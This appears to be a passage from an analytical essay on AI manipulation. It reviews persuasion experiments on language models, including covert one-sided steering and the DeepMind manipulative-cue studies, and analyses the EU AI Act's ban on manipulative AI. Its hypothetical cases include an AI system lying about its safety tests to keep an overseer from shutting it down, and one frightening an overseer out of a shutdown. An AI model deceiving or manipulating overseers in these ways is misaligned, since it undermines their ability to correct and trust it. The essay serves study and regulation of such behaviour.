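The influencer test also handles two cases that the baseline account gets wrong. A tutor who would have taught something else if the evidence had been different passes, no matter how much the student's opinions change. But a system fails if it lies about its tests, even if a colleague would otherwise have told the same lie.

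Testing whether an adviser tracks the facts is easier with an AI system than with a person, because testers can copy the system and change its records. They have to change the evidence the system sees, since an adviser can't track facts it has no access to. They also have to prevent the system from recognising the test and behaving better than usual.

Yet Gorin's false friend passes the test in this simple form. If the reasons had pointed the other way, the friend would have given different advice, because bad advice would not have built trust. Gorin instead varies how readily the target would believe the lie. If the target were so gullible that they would believe it anyway, or so suspicious that they never would, the friend would have no motive to give good advice. To catch an AI system that behaves this way, testers would have to vary what it gains from being trusted and check whether the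 quality of its advice changes.

The simple test also misses paternalistic manipulation. A system might frighten a tired overseer out of a mistaken shutdown but never oppose a correct one. It would pass the simple test because it tracks the reasons for its conclusion very well. It would fail Klenk's version because it would have used the frightening story whether or not the story helped the overseer see those reasons. Klenk's version is also more useful for mathematics, because testers can't make a theorem false, but they can give a tutor a flawed proof of a true theorem and see whether it uses the proof on a student who wouldn't notice the flaw.

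### Honest advocates

A defence lawyer and a student assigned one side of a debate both fail the influencer test, because they argue for their side whichever way the evidence points. If both are manipulators, calling someone a manipulator is a much weaker criticism.

Klenk could accept this result, because he separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. He thinks lovers often manipulate each other innocently, and that manipulation is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion. One could say the same of lawyers. But this distinction doesn't help anyone writing a rule against manipulation by AI, since the rule would forbid an AI system from helping a student practise for a debate.

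A better reply is that jurors know a defence lawyer's job is to argue for the defendant. Gorin proposes a norm of transparency, under which people shouldn't hide their intentions from someone whose interests those intentions affect. To see why this matters, suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a fact about it picked at random is favourable with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. Three favourable facts from a neutral adviser, who picks at random, are (0.8/0.4)³ = 8 times as likely if the product is good, so a customer who hears them should be 8/9, or about 89%, confident that it is.

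An advocate, however, can find three favourable facts about almost any product. A customer who knows the speaker is an advocate should stay close to 50% unless the facts are unusually strong, but one who takes the advocate for a neutral adviser will reason correctly from three true statements and end up far too confident. That customer is mistaken about how the speaker chose the facts, and a defender of the rational-agency account can cite this mistake as evidence of interference.

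An advocate can still influence people after disclosing which side it is on. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory that covers selective disclosure of information even to people who fully anticipate the sender's motives. In court, a prosecutor presents what the defence leaves out. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually have no opposing chatbot to do this, and they may not know that anyone has told their chatbot which side to take.

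### Dense claims and falling accuracy

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used models in this role. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers assigned each model a position to argue for and one of eight strategies, which included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, giving facts and evidence, and a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. They measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion from a control group that had no persuasive conversation, which is the comparison the baseline account uses.

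Instructing the models to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions. In a follow-up with one of the models, at least 36% of the effect remained after a month.

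The models persuaded people mainly by giving them evidence, which might seem reassuring on a strict reading of the rational-agency account, but much of that evidence was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model that could search the web, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims were less accurate where the models were more persuasive. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

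The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. A model producing 25 supporting claims in nine minutes probably runs out of good ones. The results fit Gorin's and Klenk's description of a manipulator well, because the number of claims mattered whether or not they were true.

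Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues found something similar among voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, they assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbots slightly strengthened existing support and had a larger effect on opponents. Facts about policy worked better than talk about personality, and in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

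Newer models don't all follow this pattern. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found no overall advantage from instructing the models to use information. The instruction cut the shift in support from 20 percentage points to 11 with GPT-5, but raised it from 17 to 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but conversations that urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, were more persuasive. So dense factual claims are one effective method among several, and the best one depends on the model.

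### Misleading people with the truth

These experiments mostly mix true claims with false ones, so they can't show how far a model could mislead people with the truth alone. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When GPT-4o argued in favour, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, or by 4.6 points if the researchers had told it to use only accurate claims. This restriction made little difference when it argued against the theories.

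Restricting a model to true claims therefore helps the better-supported side, but it doesn't remove the problem. The restricted model still moved people towards theories that were mostly false. About 6% of its claims were nonetheless false, so some of the remaining effect may have come from ordinary falsehoods.

Persuaders who are free to lie rarely mislead people using only true statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), only 51 of 3,563 conversations with human or AI persuaders contained misleading statements but no false ones. That figure may be too low, because judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they looked for.

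In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) test how models present a fixed set of facts. They gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against. Each model wrote one summary as a neutral assistant and another for an institution with a goal, such as getting a customer to invest. This reverses the influencer test, since the goal changes and the reasons stay the same. An adviser that responded only to reasons would write much the same summary both times.

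The models hardly ever left out the unfavourable facts. The average change in selection was at most 0.03, on a scale where dropping one such fact counts as 0.33. But the models tended to put favourable facts earlier, and all of them worded the facts to suit the goal, for instance by describing a cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". A rule that required a model to mention every important fact would miss most of this.

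Warning people that a model may try to persuade them reduces its influence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 participants that models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's political attitudes by about 48%. In one of their two experiments, also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. About half the influence therefore remained after the warning, and Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Some of this remaining influence may be a reasonable response to good arguments, but the experiments can't show how much.

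### A model told to argue one side

Suppose a company tells a model to persuade an overseer to keep a system running, using only true statements. There are four important facts in favour and four against, and the model presents the four in favour.

| Account | Is it manipulation? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, effect version | If the overseer's decision moves beyond the tolerance | The size of the change |
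| Baseline, incentive version | If the model gains reward by changing the overseer's mind | How the developers trained it |
| Rational agency | If the overseer takes the selection to be balanced | What the overseer believes about the model's role |
| Gorin | Yes | The model would argue the same side if the system were unsafe |
| Klenk | Yes, if it picked the facts only because they would work | How it chose what to say |

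Under the incentive version, the model may not be manipulating the overseer at all. If training rewarded it only for following instructions, the company benefits from the overseer's change of mind but the model does not. Gorin's account explains what is wrong with the company's instruction, but under that account a model would also be at fault if it began by saying it had been told to argue for one side.

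The rational-agency account separates the open advocate from the hidden one, which seems to me the most important distinction here. To do so, it has to count a false belief about the speaker's role as a way of subverting reason, even when every statement about the system is true and the overseer draws the right conclusions from them. The account then depends on more than the quality of the arguments, and a tester also has to find out what the overseer thought the model was doing.

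## Experiments that measure both manipulative tactics and changed minds

An experiment can apply both accounts by recording which tactics an AI system uses and whether people change their minds. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this in nine studies published in March 2026, building on a distinction some of them had drawn two years earlier.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Everitt, who works on causal models of incentives, and Susser, who defines manipulation as hidden influence, both contributed, so the paper draws on both literatures.

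Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, regardless of the consequences. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. If an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and they develop an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful but the process is not. On this view, manipulation always causes process harm and rational persuasion never does, although El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

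They recommend that developers pay more attention to process harm, because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also expect manipulation to lead to bad outcomes, because people choose worse when someone exploits their biases. If so, preventing manipulative tactics would also prevent much of the outcome harm.

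### Nine studies of one model

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In each country they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

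The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Two groups discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In the explicit steering group, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering group, they specified no tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The control group read arguments on a set of cards instead of talking to the model.

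Everyone gave their opinion again and then made two decisions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake an extra bonus on the investment they had chosen. In the health studies, they could consult a health adviser and trade part of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards, so they decided as though their own money was at stake.

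Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt those around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. This share stands in for the interference with reasoning that the rational-agency account describes. They measure outcome harm by how much more often people changed their beliefs or made a commitment after talking to the model than after reading the cards. This is the baseline account's comparison, with the cards as the reference policy.

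A belief change counted as a flip if someone started on the side opposite the model's goal and crossed the midpoint. It counted as strengthening if someone who already agreed, or who started at exactly 50, moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These cut-offs lose some information, because a move from 45 to 55 counts as a flip but a larger move from 5 to 45 does not.

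### Results by domain and country

The table gives the percentage of eligible participants in each group whose beliefs changed in the direction of the goal.

| Change in belief | Domain | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
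| Strengthened | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Strengthened | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The model had its largest effect in finance. Akbulut and colleagues report effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who didn't. Under explicit steering, the odds of a strengthened belief were 4.76 times as high as with the cards in finance, 1.46 times as high in policy, and 1.04 times as high in health. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants there found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that its safety training on medical topics made its conversation duller.

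Commitments changed less than beliefs. About 40% of participants signed the policy petition after talking to either version of the model, compared with 34% of those who read the cards, but the small rise in donations could have been due to chance. In finance, the share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 60% under non-explicit steering and 62% under explicit steering, while requests for a financial adviser hardly changed. In health, neither commitment changed much. Asking for an adviser may not be a sign of successful manipulation, since a person might ask because they distrust what a chatbot has told them.

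India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US had similar results in 7 of 12. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often in the policy and health studies but made more commitments. These comparisons combine participants who read cards with those who talked to the model, so they show that the three populations responded differently to the studies as a whole, but not whether the model's influence relative to the cards differed between countries. Participants also considered different policies, such as farm subsidies in India and high-speed rail in the UK.

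### More tactics, much the same effect

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to detect manipulative cues, but only in the policy conversations, where they had validated it. Cues appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in flipped beliefs, strengthened beliefs, petitions or donations.

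Explicit steering worked better than non-explicit steering in three of the eight comparisons outside the policy domain. It flipped and strengthened more beliefs in health, and strengthened more beliefs in finance. Since nobody counted cues in those conversations, we can't tell whether cues caused the difference.

Results for individual cues were also mixed. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those where the model maligned a group or made them doubt the people and institutions around them. These correlations are exploratory and were not corrected for the number tested, and the team revised them after finding an error in how it had filtered the data. The model also chose when to use each cue, so the correlation with fear may have arisen because the model appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

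The main finding shows that neither measure can replace the other. If cues had reliably predicted changed minds, developers could have counted cues before release instead of running expensive human studies, a possibility that Akbulut and colleagues raise. The finding also makes it less likely that preventing manipulative tactics would prevent much of the outcome harm. A model trained to stop using all eight cues might still change just as many minds.

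This result does not show that manipulative tactics have no effect. Both versions of the model were also making arguments, and a reply that uses three sentences to appeal to guilt has less room for facts, which were the most effective material in some of the political persuasion experiments. The tactics may have worked about as well as the arguments they replaced. They could also have made some people more likely to change their minds and others less likely, leaving the averages equal.

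The result doesn't refute either account. The rational-agency account defines manipulation without claiming that it works better than honest persuasion, so a guilt trip that persuades no better than a good argument still counts as manipulation. Under the baseline account, the verdict depends on the reference policy. In the policy domain, explicit steering flipped about 18 percentage points more beliefs when the reference is the cards, but only three or four points more when it is the non-explicit version. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the instruction to manipulate, and with a tolerance of 0.1, the model that used the most manipulative tactics would not count as manipulative.

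Cues also did not predict changed minds in a study of everyday advice. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the UK and the US talk to GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. For some of them, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as making a lonely person dependent on it, or benign. Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in either direction. The researchers then scored each conversation with nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14.

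If good advice changes people's minds as much as manipulation does, even a perfect detector of manipulation could not predict how much they change. The model's incentive mattered more for the direction of the change. Shen and colleagues found that the odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive.

Results from simulated users are very different, though they are weaker evidence about people than the human studies. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a "user" played by GPT-4o and found a correlation of −0.89 between the intensity of manipulation and the user's resistance. But another copy of GPT-4o scored the conversations, and a judge that gives high scores for manipulation may also tend to give low scores for resistance. The correlation also uses 65 averages instead of individual conversations, which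 removes most of the variation between users.

### Cards that argued for one side

The control cards in the DeepMind studies were one-sided. In the policy studies, all six cards argued for the same side. In finance, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other, and the health cards did the same with supplement reviews. So the studies compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. This is a sensible way to measure what conversation adds, but it probably understates the model's total influence, because the cards were persuading people too.

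The strength of the cards also affects which domain looks most dangerous. Explicit steering strengthened 59% of eligible beliefs in health and only 49% in finance, but finance has a much higher odds ratio because its cards had so little effect. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the health cards were more convincing because they presented their arguments as focus group reviews. If the finance cards had used enthusiastic customers instead of analysts, the same conversations might have looked much less influential.

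The researchers tested a model instructed only to help the participant decide, but they used simulated participants rather than real people. This model used cues in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% for a model that had a goal and 64.5% for one told to manipulate. Giving the model a side to argue for was enough to increase cues about twelvefold. But the rates with real people were less than half those with simulated participants, so the increase may also differ in size.

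Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", not manipulative efficacy, because a person may have changed their mind in response to a manipulative cue, a good argument or both. Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes the danger as AI altering thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways". The belief scores measure changes in belief, but they can't show that deception caused a change or that the change was negative. The researchers chose at random which side to promote, and supporting high-speed rail, for example, is not in itself harmful.

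Some of the conversations without cues were probably manipulative too. Both versions of the model were hidden advocates, and people who mistake an advocate for a neutral adviser give too much weight to the facts it selects. Participants in the policy studies rated how balanced and objective the chatbot's perspective was on a five-point scale. The average was 3.7 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering, both above the midpoint, although the model had argued for one side throughout. Under a version of the rational-agency account that counts inducing this mistake as manipulation, the figure of 8.8% is far too low.

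### What counts as a cue

The eight cues come from El-Sayed and colleagues' much longer list, which also includes flattery, fake expertise and cherry-picked information. Akbulut and colleagues consulted outside experts and kept the cues that seemed most important for protecting people's ability to deliberate. The guilt trip is clearly among the eight, but it is only one of the four tactics Irving used to keep Tonya from taking a job in another city. Nagging and sincere flattery are not on the shorter list. The false claim about rents would count only if a rater saw it as an appeal to fear, so a model could repeatedly lie about plain facts and still score zero.

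A rater also has to recognise the cues. The AI judge agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a set made up mostly of difficult cases. In another small sample of difficult cases, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 and their agreement with laypeople was −0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has a more stable idea of the cues than laypeople do. But 0.15 is still very low, which suggests that nobody has a settled standard for the hard cases. Shen and colleagues' trained raters did better, but they still gave a turn the same tactic label only 55% of the time.

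Errors of this kind weaken correlations, so if the judge misses some guilt trips and flags others that aren't there, guilt will appear less closely connected to changed minds than it is. The comparison between the two versions of the model is more reliable, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random and the difference in cue rates is too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

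### Treating every shift of opinion as manipulation

The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a simpler measure. In version 1.5 of its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write that a "significant opinion shift indicates successful persuasion and manipulation". Their main test counts any movement towards the persuader's side as a success. Their definition mentions unfair influence as an especially serious case, but the scoring doesn't check for it.

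In the new experiments in this version, from February 2026, ten recent models tried to change the opinion of another language model rather than a person, and succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations. In a second test they tried to change a model's vote, with success rates from 65% to 94%. These rates measure how easily one language model persuades another, and are little evidence of how easily it would persuade people.

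For the first version of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory had run an experiment in which 8,913 people each discussed one of nine topics, such as nuclear energy, with one of ten models. The model tried to steer them while posing as a helpful assistant. The 2026 version only summarises this work, reporting that more capable models persuaded people more often. A model could persuade more often because it is better at exploiting people or because it gives better arguments, and a developer should respond to these in opposite ways.

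The proposed remedy has the same problem. Liu and colleagues trained two models to resist persuasion by rewarding them for keeping their position on topics where they held strong views. This cut the average shift in opinion by 62% in one model and 49% in the other, without lowering their scores on coding and science tests. Those tests don't measure whether the models still change their minds when they should. A model gets the same reward for resisting a sound correction as for resisting a trick, much as Harms's penalty on changed values applied equally to a philosophy course and a drug.

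### Telling people which tactics they are facing

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith and colleagues varied what people knew about the manipulation. They adapted the harmful agent from the study by Shen and colleagues and had 488 Americans ask it for advice. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a label they could click to see the tactic, the words that expressed it and the hidden aim it might serve.

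Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's harmful goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Confidence in the final belief rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the labels did not simply leave people unsure what to think.

This is relevant to the DeepMind result because it suggests that the effect of manipulative tactics depends heavily on whether the target recognises them, which a count of cues can't measure. It also comes close to testing Strudler's definition, under which an influence is manipulation if it would not work on a person who knew about it. On that reading, roughly 12 of the 15 points depended on people not knowing what the agent was doing.

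That estimate calls for caution for two reasons. First, the agent had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, so people who saw labels may have faced fewer tactics as well as knowing more about them. Second, everyone in the study talked to a manipulative agent, so we can't tell whether labels would also have made people ignore an honest adviser. If they would have, some of the reduction reflects general distrust rather than insight into the tactics. A group that saw false labels on honest advice would help settle this.

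The labels were also more accurate than any outside tester's could be, because the agent planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed the plan. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than expected by chance.

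## The European ban on manipulative AI, which requires both tests

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. To apply it, an authority needs evidence both of how a system influenced people and of what they would otherwise have decided. The ban covers anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in the Union, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explains how to establish each element of a violation. An authority must show all of them, with a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, and between the behaviour and the harm.

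| Wording of Article 5(1)(a) | Account it expresses | What an authority has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Rational agency | How the system influences people |
| "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Rational agency | That people could judge their options much less well |
| "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" | Baseline | What people would have decided without the influence |
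| "significant harm" | Neither | That serious harm followed or is reasonably likely |

The Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system's release, so it doesn't protect a laboratory overseer who is judging an unreleased model. It could protect an overseer at a hospital that already uses the system.

### The technique and the informed decision

The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique, but the European Commission does. Subliminal techniques include images too brief to notice and any other influence that works while people are unaware of it, of how it operates, or of its effect on their decisions and values. This is close to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading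 information.

*Recital 29* of the Act's preamble extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't resist. Guilt trips and nagging could therefore qualify, although the hidden-influence definition leaves them out.

An AI system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no person intended it to be. The European Commission's example is a system that learns to manipulate because doing so gets better ratings from the people who train it, which causal modellers would call a control incentive. The Commission also includes systems that picked up manipulative behaviour from their training data, whether or not that behaviour is rewarded. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions, and a chatbot's accidental falsehoods may not count either.

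To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand the relevant information, the options, the risks and benefits of each and, where it matters, how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour. Authorities normally judge this for an average member of the group the system targets. The European Commission takes this standard from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The standard isn't statistical, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of users reasoned badly.

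This gives authorities a workable standard for how well people normally reason, but it is least useful when a chatbot adapts its tactics to each user. In such cases, the Commission allows authorities to examine the effect on particular individuals instead.

### Three readings of "otherwise"

The European Commission describes the comparison with what people would otherwise have done in three ways, which can give different results. For manipulative techniques, it compares people's decisions with those they would have made without the techniques. For deceptive content, it compares them with the decisions people would have made without any interaction with the AI system or the content. To separate manipulation from persuasion, it asks what people would have decided if they had been fully aware of the influences on them, which is close to Strudler's counterfactual.

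The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured effect. In Google DeepMind's finance study, one group talked to a model given manipulative instructions. The share of that group who changed sides was 30 percentage points higher than among people who read cards, but only three points higher than among people who talked to the same model without those instructions.

The wording of Article 5(1)(a) fits the narrower comparison better. The technique has to impair a person's ability to decide, and the word "thereby" ties the changed decision to that impairment. Comparing the system with no system at all would also count the effect of any good arguments in the conversation. However, the narrower comparison requires a version of the system that lacks only the technique, and an authority may have to ask the provider to build one.

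### "Objective or effect", and attempts that fail

To be banned, a technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. According to the European Commission, the objective can belong to the provider, the company using the system or the system itself. The effect does not have to be intended. For example, a provider might design a well-being chatbot to keep people healthy, but the chatbot pushes users into extreme exercise without rest or water. The ban still applies if the provider failed to take suitable precautions.

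The ban can also apply before the effect has happened. An authority needs sufficient indication that the system can cause it, based on scientific knowledge and on how the system influences people in real life.

This matters for failed attempts. Suppose the hospital's system lies about its safety tests, but the overseer sees through the lie and shuts the system down. The word "objective" seems to cover the attempt, but the same sentence also requires a changed decision, and the Commission always requires a plausible link between technique and behaviour. A single failed lie is therefore weak evidence of a breach. But an authority can ask whether the same lie would deceive an average overseer. If it would, the system isn't cleared just because this overseer saw through it. A lie that nobody could believe probably falls outside the ban.

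The harm must also be significant. It can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it may fall on someone other than the person the system influenced. Authorities consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. The European Commission says a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. On the rational-agency account, a good result doesn't stop an influence from being manipulation.

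### How the guidelines separate lawful persuasion

The European Commission describes persuasion as being open about the system's aims, giving accurate information, and helping people weigh it for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Consent can also matter, so a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it discloses them and users freely consent. Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and complying with data protection and consumer law makes a practice more likely to be lawful.

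Who benefits is a less reliable sign on the Commission's list. The Commission says manipulation often serves the manipulator at the target's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. But an honest salesperson gains from a sale, and someone who frightens a friend out of a bad decision may gain nothing.

### Teaching, a preempted lie and selected facts

Suppose the system truthfully explains a fault in another model, and the overseer cancels that model's launch. The baseline element is present because the overseer would otherwise have approved the launch, and the cancellation may cost the developer a great deal of money. But however large the change of mind or the loss, the ban doesn't apply, because the explanation used none of the banned techniques and improved the overseer's ability to decide.

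Now suppose the system falsely says that it passed its safety tests, the overseer keeps it running, and patients are likely to suffer serious harm. The technique was deceptive, and the overseer couldn't make an informed decision. But if the system had left out the lie or sent no message, a colleague would have told the same lie and the overseer would still have approved. The overseer would have decided differently only if they had been fully aware.

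On a literal reading, the ban doesn't cover the preempted lie. An authority could still act against the system by showing that its lies are capable of changing an average overseer's decision. The result depends on whether the average overseer is assumed to have a dishonest colleague, which the European Commission doesn't address.

In the last case, the system presents four true facts in favour of keeping it running and omits four equally important facts against. The overseer believes it is a neutral adviser and approves, but would have refused after hearing all eight. The Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The overseer also did not know enough about the risks to make an informed decision. If serious harm to patients is likely, the ban probably applies.

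The case is less clear if the system announces that it will argue for one side. Its openness makes this look more like lawful persuasion, but the overseer still hasn't heard the risks. An overseer who can easily consult someone else can probably make an informed decision, but one who relies on the system for all information about it may not be able to.

The harm condition alone would exclude much one-sided persuasion from the ban. A chatbot that uses selected facts to change someone's opinion of high-speed rail is unlikely to cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, even if the person never learns which side it was arguing for.

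### Fewer false positives, more false negatives

A rule that requires both tests mistakes legitimate influence for manipulation only if both tests do, but it misses any manipulation that either test misses.

Suppose the baseline test wrongly flags 40% of legitimate conversations and the rational-agency test wrongly flags 5%. A rule that requires both tests wrongly flags at most 5%, and only 2% if their errors are independent. But if the baseline test misses 20% of manipulative conversations and the rational-agency test misses 10%, the combined rule misses between 20% and 30%, and 28% if the errors are independent. The harm condition then excludes any remaining case in which serious harm is unlikely.

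Because the rule requires both tests, it protects honest teachers, whom the baseline test alone would wrongly count as manipulators. But it can miss the preempted lie, because the baseline test misses it. The rational-agency test can also miss Gorin's false friend, who gives good advice for two months to prepare for a lie, until the friend tells the lie.

This trade-off makes some sense for a ban with such large fines, which the European Commission cites as a reason to interpret the ban narrowly. It would make less sense for a training objective, where a missed case can teach the system that the tactic works. Consumer law covers some of the cases the ban misses because it has no threshold of significant harm. But it also tests whether a practice could lead consumers to decisions they would not otherwise have made, so it has the same problem with the preempted lie.

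### The terms that the 2023 draft left undefined

According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the privacy research group Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal banned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected that Parliament's June 2023 draft left its central terms undefined.

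For purposeful manipulation, they proposed the criteria of incentive, intent and covertness from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, but warned that relying on covertness would make guilt trips hard to classify. They defined an informed decision as one made with full comprehension, accurate and sufficient information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The last condition would have made part of the ban redundant, because proving that a banned technique was used would also prove that the decision was uninformed.

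The final Act still defines none of the three techniques. Legislators did remove the term "personality traits", which Franklin and colleagues had also criticised, from the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. They also replaced the draft's explicit exception for therapy with a passage in the preamble about lawful medical treatment.

The guidelines supply much of what was missing. Their description of subliminal techniques closely follows one that Franklin and colleagues had recommended, and their description of an informed decision omits the redundant feature. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

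Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system can change what people want long before they act on it. Legislators kept "behaviour" without adding preferences. The European Commission counts interference with opinions and beliefs as part of the impairment, and the preamble includes harm that builds up over time, but the ban still requires a decision. A recommender that slowly radicalises a user therefore falls outside the ban unless a seriously harmful decision follows or is reasonably likely to.

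### Enforcement up to December 2026

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A year later, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In May 2026, the European Commission noted in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that member states were still designating authorities and had little practical experience of the bans. The Commission gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement rules, a year later than the Future of Privacy Forum does. If the Commission's date is correct, authorities had been able to use those rules for only four months by early December 2026.

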